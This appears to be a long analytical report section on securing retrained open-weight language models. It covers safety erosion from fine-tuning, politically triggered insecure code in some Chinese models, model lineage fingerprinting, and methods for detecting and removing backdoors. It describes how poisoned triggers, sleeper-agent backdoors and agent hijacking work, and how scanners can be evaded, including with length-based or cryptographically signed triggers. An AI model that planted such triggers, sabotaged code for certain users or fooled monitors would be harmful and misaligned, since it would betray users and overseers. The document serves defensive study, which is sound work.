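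Ordinary safety tests can also miss a backdoor planted through poisoned training data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples containing a trigger and refusals without it. The retrained model gave the worst kind of answer to 63.3% of harmful requests that included the trigger, but to 4.2% of those without it, not far above the original model's 1.8%.

### Repairing the safeguards

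Careful retraining can improve a model's security. A company can train for refusals, just as Thomson's developers trained for political neutrality. The simplest method is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the task data, so that training optimises for refusals as well as the task. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate of worst-scoring answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original model's 5.5%.

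The model's original developer can repeat its full safety training after each update. A retrainer usually lacks the data and the money for that, but it does have the original model to compare with. Han and Takahashi used this advantage to build a patch, which they call SDA. They measured the original assistant's average features on harmful and on harmless prompts, and took the difference as a direction v, scaled to length 1. They then changed selected tables of weights W in the retrained model by

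ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

This multiplies the part of the table's output that lies along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, as in the small models, the model's internal signal for a harmful request becomes 20% stronger at that point. The calculation takes a minute or two on one processor, and the same patch can be applied to every model retrained from that original.

The researchers compared SDA with two older methods on the eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B. SafetyLock adjusts the features while the model runs, and RESTA adds a correction to all the weights. The table shows the average change, in points.

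| Repair | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SDA | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

SDA and RESTA more than made up for the average loss on harmful requests, with little apparent downside. But these small models scored only 7.3 out of 100 for general ability before the repair, so that score could not fall much further. On the versions of Qwen3.5-27B, SDA raised scores by 5.6 points on harmful requests but lowered them by 7.6 points on harmless ones and 2.5 points in general ability. It also lowered the overall scores of three of the eight Llama versions. Han and Takahashi used fixed test prompts, not jailbreaks designed to defeat the patch.

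Emergent misalignment can persist after a repair that appears to work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 35 training steps on correct health information left one model misaligned in only 0.5% of answers. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that researchers trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Its misalignment rate on the standard questions fell to 0.1%, but it still misbehaved on two of the eight questions when the system prompt resembled the original coding task. A company that repairs a model should therefore also test it with prompts that resemble the data that caused the damage.

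*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences that work before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another.

Automation may make it cheaper to address more problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise further training against ten kinds of failure, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and largely preserved general ability. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, cautions that the training may have damaged abilities nobody measured. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a company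 that later retrains a repaired model for a new product would have to test the safeguards again.

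## Does it matter who made the original model, and in which country?

Many of the models that Western companies retrain come from China, and some American politicians consider that a danger in itself. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report comparing these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than radios on a mast, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

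The case that the original model's maker and country matter combines several worries that need separate evidence. The maker might have sabotaged the model. Political training might have unintentionally made it less secure. Its safeguards might be weaker than those of American models. The maker's government might force the maker to act against its customers. The maker might also keep some access to the model after customers download it.

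### Code that gets worse for some customers

The most direct evidence concerns political training. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the American cybersecurity software company tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. The researchers varied a phrase in the system prompt that described who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan. They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model then judged how secure the code was.

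Booz Allen, a contractor to the American government, ran a similar comparison in May 2026 on four Chinese models and the American model Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), gives the results as changes in a vulnerability score. Hirundo, which sells a service for removing unwanted behaviour from models, tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes the task, which was to build a web service where users store private secrets. Hirundo ran each finished service and attacked it with ready-made exploits, which is a stricter test than having a language model review the code.

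| Tester | Model | Customer in the prompt | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | Industrial control system in Tibet | No customer | 27.2% of answers vulnerable, against 19% |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | US government agency | No customer | Vulnerability score 130% higher |
| Luria | Qwen3-Coder | US defence contractor | Chinese defence contractor | 19% more likely to be hackable |
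| Luria | Qwen3-Coder, told to write secure code | US defence contractor | Neutral customers | 27% more likely to be hackable |

Only CrowdStrike's row gives the underlying rates. The absolute gap is 8.2 percentage points, and the relative gap is 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". When the prompt mentioned no customer, DeepSeek-R1 was not much worse than a Western open model, which wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time according to Lawfare. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers, and the Tibet result appears to be the largest increase among the 121 versions, so luck probably inflated it. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to luck, because the phrases that significantly worsened the code included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The judging model's verdicts matched a human's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers,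 and random misjudgements would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

Booz Allen's 130% is a relative change in a score, so it doesn't mean most of the programs had flaws. When the customer was the American government, two other Chinese models scored 5% and 20% worse, the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and Claude's improved by 18%. According to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, the researchers made 3,389 test runs but could score only 1,016, because the models often refused. That leaves about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and many kinds of customer. Booz Allen also has an interest in the outcome, since it promotes its own ability to test foreign models and used these results to call for a ban.

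Hirundo's 19% is also a relative gap, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the apps were hackable. Hirundo built 190 apps for each contractor. If 57 of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, a 19% increase would mean 68 for the American one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If the numbers were 133 and 158, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The test with the security instruction was smaller, with 70 apps for the American contractor and 140 for neutral customers.

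Hirundo also reports a 28% relative increase in apps that exposed each user's secrets to all other users when the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group. But its headline results switch between two measures of insecurity and between different comparison customers. A tester with that many possible comparisons will find some gaps by chance, so the results would be more convincing if another team repeated the same comparisons.

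Together, the three tests make it likely that some Chinese models write less secure code for some customers, but they don't establish how large the effect is. Booz Allen and Hirundo both tested Qwen3-Coder and got very different figures, though they also measured different things.

### A learned association or a planted backdoor?

A model can learn an unintended association that makes it write worse code for some customers, even if nobody planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks this is the more plausible explanation for DeepSeek-R1's behavior. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training a model to comply might teach it to link words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general. The model might then behave badly when a prompt contains those words, including by writing worse code. This would be a form of emergent misalignment.

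DeepSeek-R1's other behaviour fits this explanation. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. Before some of these refusals, its written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. A saboteur who wanted to hide a backdoor would have little reason to make the model openly refuse requests on the same subjects.

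Booz Allen found a similar political pattern when it asked models to build tools for American agencies. It paired each request about China with a matching one about Russia, for example to detect Chinese or Russian hackers. Booz Allen reports in the appendix that the Chinese models accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". They can't have done so on every attempt, because the average refusal rates in Booz Allen's own chart are no higher than 80%. Still, the contrast suggests that the models were avoiding subjects sensitive in China, rather than refusing to work for American agencies in general.

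The association explanation is less obviously right for Hirundo's American defence contractor, because Chinese censors don't usually suppress that subject. Qwen3-Coder might have learned hostility to the American military from its training text, but nobody has tested this.

The size of the gaps doesn't show whether they are deliberate. Many experimental backdoors work in most attempts, so an eight-point increase in vulnerable code would be an unreliable form of sabotage by comparison. But a state that wanted deniability might prefer a small effect. The training data and the developer's internal records would be much better evidence of intent, and outsiders have neither. Intent matters because attackers who planted a flaw would already know where to look for it, without having to search.

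As of August 2026, there was no public evidence of a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model, according to Silicon Sands News, a newsletter for investors. A newsletter is weak authority for such a broad claim, but the companies with the most reason to announce a backdoor have not shown one either. Booz Allen saw no models inserting backdoors into code and acknowledges it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors" and compares the models to sleeper agents, but Hirundo's experiment measured a difference in security, not intent.

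The public record may be incomplete, since the House chairmen's report has a classified annex. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger, so the lack of a public discovery is only somewhat reassuring.

### How the safeguards compare

The most detailed government tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

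GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks where it had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and the request didn't sound malicious. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

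For a company that builds an agent, the most relevant test is for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. CAISI put such instructions into emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system repeatedly adapted its attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed models. This second test used only one malicious task and one route of attack.

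CAISI tested the safeguards of the American models as the public gets them, including any filters that their developers run outside the model. GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards trained into its weights. This comparison is realistic for a company choosing between renting an American model and downloading a Chinese one, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers train weaker safeguards. Testing that would require comparing GLM-5.2 with American open-weight models run without filters.

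CAISI also has a national interest in the results. When it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, NIST quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't invalidate the measurements, and the favourable findings about GLM-5.2 suggest that CAISI doesn't just report what the Secretary would like. A joint evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute offers some check on national bias. According to CAISI, it found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop the model from trying to develop attacks.

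NIST records that Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. The House chairmen write that NIST has identified Z.ai's model as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks so far. According to their report, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the newest model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is mainly a danger to the attackers' targets. A company that retrains the model for customer service doesn't become easier to hack because a criminal has removed the safeguards from another copy. Retraining can weaken the safeguards in the company's own copy, which does matter to the company, but the same risk applies to American models.

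### What the maker and its government can do after the download

Governments can influence a model before its release. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law imposes political requirements and requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The Chinese government may therefore know more about a model's weaknesses than the foreign companies that retrain it.

Once a company has downloaded the weights, neither the maker nor its government can change that copy. They can change the next version, so the company would need to repeat its tests each time it upgrades. They can also withhold new versions or charge more for them. The House chairmen point out that some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a downloaded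 model can remain in use even if the developer later changes the terms for newer ones, as IANS notes in its account of the report.

Customers of American companies face a similar risk. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The interruption lasted 18 days, according to Silicon Sands News. A company running its own retrained copy of a Chinese model would have been unaffected, so being able to keep a copy mattered more here than the supplier's nationality.

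A company's own government may also force it to stop using a model. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

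The fear that a model secretly sends data to its developer is weakest when the model runs locally, because weights are numbers and can't open a network connection by themselves. Silicon Sands News cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, as saying that a model run locally or by a third party doesn't automatically contact its developer. According to IANS, the House committees accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China if a company hosts the model on American servers. If a company instead sends its customers' messages to the Chinese developer's own online service, the developer receives them.

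Running a model locally doesn't remove every risk of this kind. Malicious code in the downloaded files could connect to an outside server, and an agent with network access could send data out if a backdoor or a hijacker caused it to. A company can limit both risks by blocking connections that the product doesn't need. But blocking connections doesn't protect against insecure code because, as Luria points out, the weakness is inside the programs the model writes.

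### Proposals for a ban, and the case against them

The chairmen make 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to evaluate Chinese models systematically. They also propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product. Bot Mutiny reports that the ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow exceptions. The chairmen also want an American programme to develop open-weight models.

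CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, makes a broader argument for restrictions. It argues that wide adoption of Chinese AI gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads security weaknesses, even without sabotage or any other action by Beijing. This is a reasonable concern about a country's dependence on one source of new models, but it is much less of a reason for an individual company to worry about a copy it already holds.

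The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times quoted industry experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026)). The newspaper and the chairmen both have an obvious interest in the matter, but the warning about costs is consistent with the chairmen's own finding that American developers offer no open-weight alternative with the same combination of price and performance.

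Checking a supplier's nationality misses many of the attacks that companies face. A domestic supplier can pass on poisoned data or a malicious adapter, and a criminal can upload an altered copy of an American model under a misspelt name. Chinese models also differ from one another. In Booz Allen's test of code for the American government, Kimi K2.5 showed no gap, while Qwen3-Coder showed a large one. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, according to CAISI.

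Country labels are also hard to apply to models of mixed origin. Cisco, which sells security products and has its own tool for tracing models, points out that a rule based on the publisher's country could miss an American company's model built on Chinese weights, such as some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Cisco recommends choosing evidence that fits the specific concern. A rule about exposed data should be based on who hosts the model and who can update it, and a rule about inherited weaknesses should be based on the model's weights, training and behaviour.

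Country still matters for deliberate sabotage because tests can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor, so a buyer has to consider who had the opportunity and motive to plant one. The Chinese government has an obvious motive to sabotage a system that writes software for the American navy, and the consequences of being wrong would be very serious, so it is sensible to exclude Chinese originals even without proof of a backdoor. The case for exclusion is much weaker for a model that summarises customers' complaints, because an attacker would gain less and the company can limit the model's access.

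### Which effects survive retraining

The most relevant result comes from Hirundo, which altered Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, then repeated its tests. None of the three gaps remained, and the altered model built working apps on ten other coding tasks as often as the original, according to Luria.

Luria presents this as proof that the political alignment caused the gaps, but the evidence is weaker than that because Hirundo compared only the original model and its own altered version. The same amount of retraining on something unrelated might also have shifted the results, and testing a third model retrained that way would have helped to separate the two explanations. CrowdStrike had already run DeepSeek-R1's downloaded weights directly, although Hirundo describes its own experiment as the first to locate the problem in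 a model's weights. Since Hirundo sells the repair, independent testers should repeat the comparison, which they can do because the altered model is public.

The evidence is better that retraining can change a model's political answers. Hirundo reports that, on its own set of politically sensitive questions, the share of censored or party-aligned answers from another Qwen model fell from 89.8% to 2.8%. Thomson's developers also greatly improved political neutrality. But a model that answers questions about Taiwan fairly might still write worse code for a Taiwanese customer, so a company would have to test for that separately.

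Retraining can also pass the bias to an American model. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and found largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. Excluding models with Chinese weights would therefore still leave some models with this behaviour.

None of these tests involved ordinary commercial retraining, such as fine-tuning on a company's own programs. Training examples that never mention a politically sensitive customer would do little to remove the association, so it might well survive, but nobody has measured how often it does. The question has little relevance to many products. Airbnb's model doesn't need to write software to run its assistant or summarize support cases, and Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model in which Booz Allen found no gap.

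A company whose retrained model writes software can give it the same tasks for different customers and compare the results. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, as in CrowdStrike's test, the company would need about 400 programs for each customer, assuming that the programs are independent and it uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

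## Can an organisation find and remove what it has inherited?

A company that already suspects a particular flaw can test for it, for example by comparing the code a model writes for different customers. But it has no reason to suspect most inherited weaknesses, and ordinary tests don't trigger a planted backdoor. In those cases, the company can only examine the model itself, by checking how closely it resembles other models, comparing its weights with those of an earlier version, and studying what it produces when testers probe it in unusual ways.

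### Establishing the lineage

Knowing which original a model was retrained from matters for security because the original's known weaknesses may also affect the retrained model, and because some tests for hidden behaviour need the original's weights. Uploaders fill in the label naming the original themselves, so a buyer may want to check it with a fingerprint, a numerical summary of a model that remains recognisable after retraining.

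Chang and colleagues compared two kinds of model fingerprint. Cisco's weight fingerprint combines five measurements of the stored weights into one similarity score. For its behaviour fingerprint, VAIL runs each model on the same fixed text, approximates the resulting calculation with a simpler linear one, and records numbers that describe how strongly the linear version stretches its input in different directions.

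They applied both to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose documentation gives their true lineage. For each Nemotron model, they counted the Qwen models among its nearest neighbours, which were the 100 most similar models in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159 and the 15 most similar in Cisco's catalogue of 184.

| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights |
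|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Meta's Llama weights | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Share expected from the catalogue alone | 14.9% | 12.0% |

Models with Qwen ancestry still resembled Qwen models after being retrained and released under a new publisher's name. They had 1.89 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected when compared by behaviour, and 1.74 times as many when compared by weights. Both methods also put the three groups in the documented order, which would very rarely happen by chance.

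Despite their different averages, the two groups overlap a great deal. When compared by weights, models in the group built on Qwen had between one and five Qwen models among their 15 neighbours, and the range was the same for the group built on NVIDIA's own weights. A buyer who counted three Qwen neighbours for an undocumented model therefore couldn't tell which group it belonged to. Comparing the model directly with one suspected parent might be more informative, but the study didn't measure how often that would identify the right parent.

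The middle row of the table also shows why similarity is evidence of descent but not proof. Models built on NVIDIA's weights had more Qwen neighbours than expected when compared by behaviour, but not when compared by weights. NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate some of its training text, which could make its models behave like Qwen even if they inherited no Qwen weights. Chang and colleagues say they can't tell whether this or differences between the two catalogues explain the result. Two models may also resemble each other because they share a design, a tokenizer or training data. The researchers call one model the parent of another only if they have documents that name the parent and the method, a direct check of the saved weights, or an authoritative third-party analysis. A surprising fingerprint is still a good reason to ask the supplier for such documents.

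Someone may also fake a lineage. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, argue that an adversary can fool methods that rely only on static similarity. Their alternative checks whether a supposed parent, its child and the difference between them fit together. If θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the parent and the child, and θ_start is the parent's own starting point, they build a third model with the weights

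θ_start + θ_P − θ_C

This third model should represent what fine-tuning changed or erased. If the child descends from the claimed parent, the parent's knowledge on test inputs should equal the part the child has plus the part the third model has. A clear mismatch therefore counts against the claimed parent, but a match alone doesn't prove descent. The check also needs the parent's starting weights, which a buyer would usually have to get from the parent's owner.

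### Which model came first?

Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one is the parent. A buyer needs to know this because weaknesses pass only from parent to child. Ogawa and colleagues infer which model is the parent from the probability that each assigns to training examples. Fine-tuning on a task raises that probability, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase.

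For a possible parent f and child m, they calculate the average change in log-probability on each task, going from f to m. They then score the pair as

s(f → m) = largest change − max(second-largest change, size of the most negative change)

A true parent should differ from its child on only one task, so the first term should be large and the second close to zero. In an invented example, a company retrains an original model O on mathematics to produce M, then retrains M on summaries to produce S. Mathematics training raises the log-probability of mathematics examples by 0.8, and summary training raises the log-probability of summaries by 0.5.

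| Possible parent and child | Change on mathematics | Change on summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| O → M | +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| M → S | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| O → S | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| S → M | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

M scores higher than O as the parent of S, and the reversed pair scores below zero. The method then chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

On 25 family trees of seven or nine models, this method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual fine-tuning examples. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in the smaller trees. With only similar examples, accuracy fell to 56%, and to 23% in the trees built from an 8-billion-weight Llama model, which is worse than assuming that every model descended directly from the original. A buyer will seldom have another company's training examples, so the lower figures are more realistic.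 Even these may be too high, because the researchers knew the original model and every task in advance, and no model was missing from the tree.

These tests assumed that the investigator could not see any weights. When the researchers used the weights of every model, they recovered every parent-child link in their trees by linking the models whose weights were closest, but this did not show which model was the parent. A company that downloads its models is therefore much better able to identify a model's parent than one that rents them, provided that the true parent is also available to download.

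### Examining what retraining changed

Once a company knows the parent, it can subtract the parent's weights from the child's. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the result to look for behaviour that fine-tuning added. For one table of weights, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition breaks the difference, ΔW, into a sum of simple changes, from the largest to the smallest:

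ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the table's input, each u is the pattern that the change adds to the table's output, and each σ is the strength of that change. The researchers kept the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two tables in every layer. While the model ran, they measured how closely the model's features lined up with each pattern, and recorded the highest and lowest values that ordinary inputs produced. They flagged any input whose values fell outside this range. A backdoor's trigger tends to produce such values because it activates a change that ordinary inputs rarely activate.

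The tests covered nine combinations of trigger type and training method. In each, the planted trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. In eight, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the answers to prompts with the trigger. It flagged 67% in the ninth, where the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the sample of ordinary conversations. Detection was much better with other trigger words. False alarms stayed below 1%.

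The false-alarm rate depends on how much ordinary traffic the monitor has already processed. If n comparable inputs arrive in random order, the last has a chance of about 1/n of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers would have 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 inputs would be enough to keep the rate at or below about 1%, though the actual rate can fall below 1% much sooner.

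This method flags a trigger only when somebody uses it. After each alarm, the monitor widens its normal range to include the new value, so it might not flag the same trigger again. The company would have to act on the first alarm or keep flagged inputs from widening the range.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried inspecting models before deployment. They ran a million conversations through the assistant versions of OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and examined the conversations that lined up most and least with each direction. For Qwen, these included Chinese political essays, and all three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But this method would miss a trigger that appears in none of the conversations. It may also miss subjects that are in the training data, since political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the OLMo training examples they sampled,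 yet no direction reflected it.

The subtraction also can't reveal anything that was already in the original, because it leaves only the update. Comparing Thomson with Snowdon would show what Thomson Reuters' training changed, and comparing Snowdon with Qwen would show what the joint laboratory changed, but neither would show what Alibaba had trained into Qwen. If a supplier also publishes the raw model from before its assistant training, a buyer can subtract that to see what the assistant training changed. Subtracting the weights from before pretraining reveals nothing useful, because they were only random numbers. When the researchers analysed the weights without subtracting anything, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

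A company can therefore use weight-difference analysis to check an adapter, an outsourced fine-tune or its own retraining data. The method is of little use if the original developer planted a backdoor in the earliest weights available.

### Searching for the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a search for backdoors that needs only the suspect model. It works because a model often memorises the examples that taught it a backdoor and can be made to repeat them.

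The researchers give the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's message. With no message to answer, the model continues from memory, and it often writes out something close to a training example. They collect 510 of these outputs, using different settings for how the model chooses its words, and look for fragments that recur. They then test each fragment in front of ordinary questions for three signs of a trigger:

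- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question that follows it.
- The model becomes unusually certain about what to write next.
- The answer differs sharply from the one it gives without the fragment.

Finally, they take the ten fragments with the strongest signs and check whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The test set contained 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose trigger made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Two older scanners detected fewer of the fixed-sentence models.

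Parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor, so the search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that was quite unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on the clean models, but there were only 13 of them. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. But false alarms are less of a problem here than with file scanners, because the scanner gives the company a suspected trigger that it can test.

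A clean scan is useful evidence against the kind of backdoor the scanner was designed to find. The scanner missed six of the 47, or 13%, so a company that started with a 10% suspicion of such a backdoor could lower it to about 1.4% after a clean scan. But it relies on the trigger being a fixed piece of text that the model learned from examples by ordinary fine-tuning. It would probably miss Wen and colleagues' backdoors that respond to the length of the input, because no recurring piece of text triggers them. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore text that only nearly matches the trigger, which would make a partly recovered trigger useless.

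They describe their method as needing no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the search but less true of the final check, which detected the fixed sentence by comparing answers and the insecure code by using a program that finds security flaws. A company would need a suitable check for each harm it was worried about, such as the model sending files to a stranger.

The researchers scanned models whose most recent training had planted the backdoor. Retraining on a company's own data could weaken the model's memory of the poisoned examples without fully removing the backdoor, so the company should scan the model both before and after retraining.

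### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company that finds a trigger can train the model to respond to it normally. If it finds no trigger but still suspects a backdoor, it can plant a harmless backdoor with a trigger it knows, then train the model to ignore that trigger. This might also remove the unknown backdoor if the two rely on some of the same internal mechanisms.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They planted two known triggers and added a term to the training loss that pulled those triggers' features close together. The unknown trigger's features moved towards the same region, and it began to produce the same response as the known triggers. The researchers then trained the model to give correct answers when the known triggers were present. The table shows the original attack's average success rate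 on the task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

| Treatment | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Mixing in clean original weights, then fine-tuning | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Planting and removing known backdoors | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The last row averages 4.41%, and the treated models labelled ordinary reviews about as accurately as before. The method in the third row needs original weights that the company knows are clean, so the company can't use it if it suspects the original model.

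Most of these backdoors were simple. In the film-review tests, for instance, the trigger only made the model begin its answer with "Aha". Huang and colleagues tried a similar treatment on agents built from Qwen3-8B. These agents had backdoors that made them delete files, change passwords or transfer money when they encountered a particular place name, network address, language or writing style.

Planting the known backdoor sometimes erased the unknown one. In 19 experiments, the unknown backdoor's trigger instead set off the new, harmless action, which the researchers call rerouting. Ten of the unknown backdoors survived partially and 15 survived fully. Removing the known backdoor then cleared most of what was left. The table counts a backdoor as cleared if its success rate ended below 5%, and includes those that planting had already erased.

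| Backdoors in the model | What the researchers removed | Original backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown | Their own, by training the agent to ignore its trigger | 21 of 22 |
| One unknown | Their own, by training the agent to report its trigger and decline the harmful action | 14 of 18 |
| Two to four unknown | Their own, by training the agent to ignore its trigger | 19 of 21 |
| Two to four, one of them known | The known one | 52 of 60 others |

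The bottom row assumes that the company has found one of the attacker's triggers, so the row above it is closer to the usual situation. Finding one still helps, because removing it is likely to remove others that the company hasn't found.

The treatment may not work as well on a real attacker's backdoors. The researchers trained their agents to announce each trigger, for example with "Magic location detected!", so that they could measure recognition separately from the harmful action. A real attacker has no reason to do this. All place-name triggers shared one announcement, and all language triggers shared another. When the known and unknown triggers were of the same type, the original attack never survived the planting step intact, probably because the shared announcement connected them.

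The treatment also left behind the traces of trigger detection that Huang and colleagues found in a model's middle layers. They didn't test whether later training could reconnect these traces to a harmful action. The Llama backdoors that disappeared and later returned make this a reasonable worry, especially for a company that retrains its model often.

The small success rate that remains may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Neither study tested the treatment on backdoors designed to survive later training, like those of Cui and colleagues.

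A more basic problem is that the company can't measure how well the treatment worked. The researchers knew how many backdoors they had cleared because they had planted them and kept the triggers. A company that treats a suspect model learns only that the backdoor it planted itself is gone. The treatment may still be worthwhile for an agent with access to files or money, since it reduced ordinary task success by only about four percentage points in the agent experiments. But the company shouldn't treat it as a reason to give the agent more access.

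### The theoretical limit

Better scanners will detect more backdoors, but they can't detect every possible one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Part of the input serves as a message and another part as its signature. If f is the clean model, the backdoored model f′ is

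f′(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature
f′(x) = f(x), otherwise

The attacker holds the secret key and can add a valid signature to almost any input by changing it slightly. A tester who only queries the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model f′ differs from the original model f. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor this way, for any original model f. Seeing a few of the attacker's inputs doesn't help the tester produce new ones.

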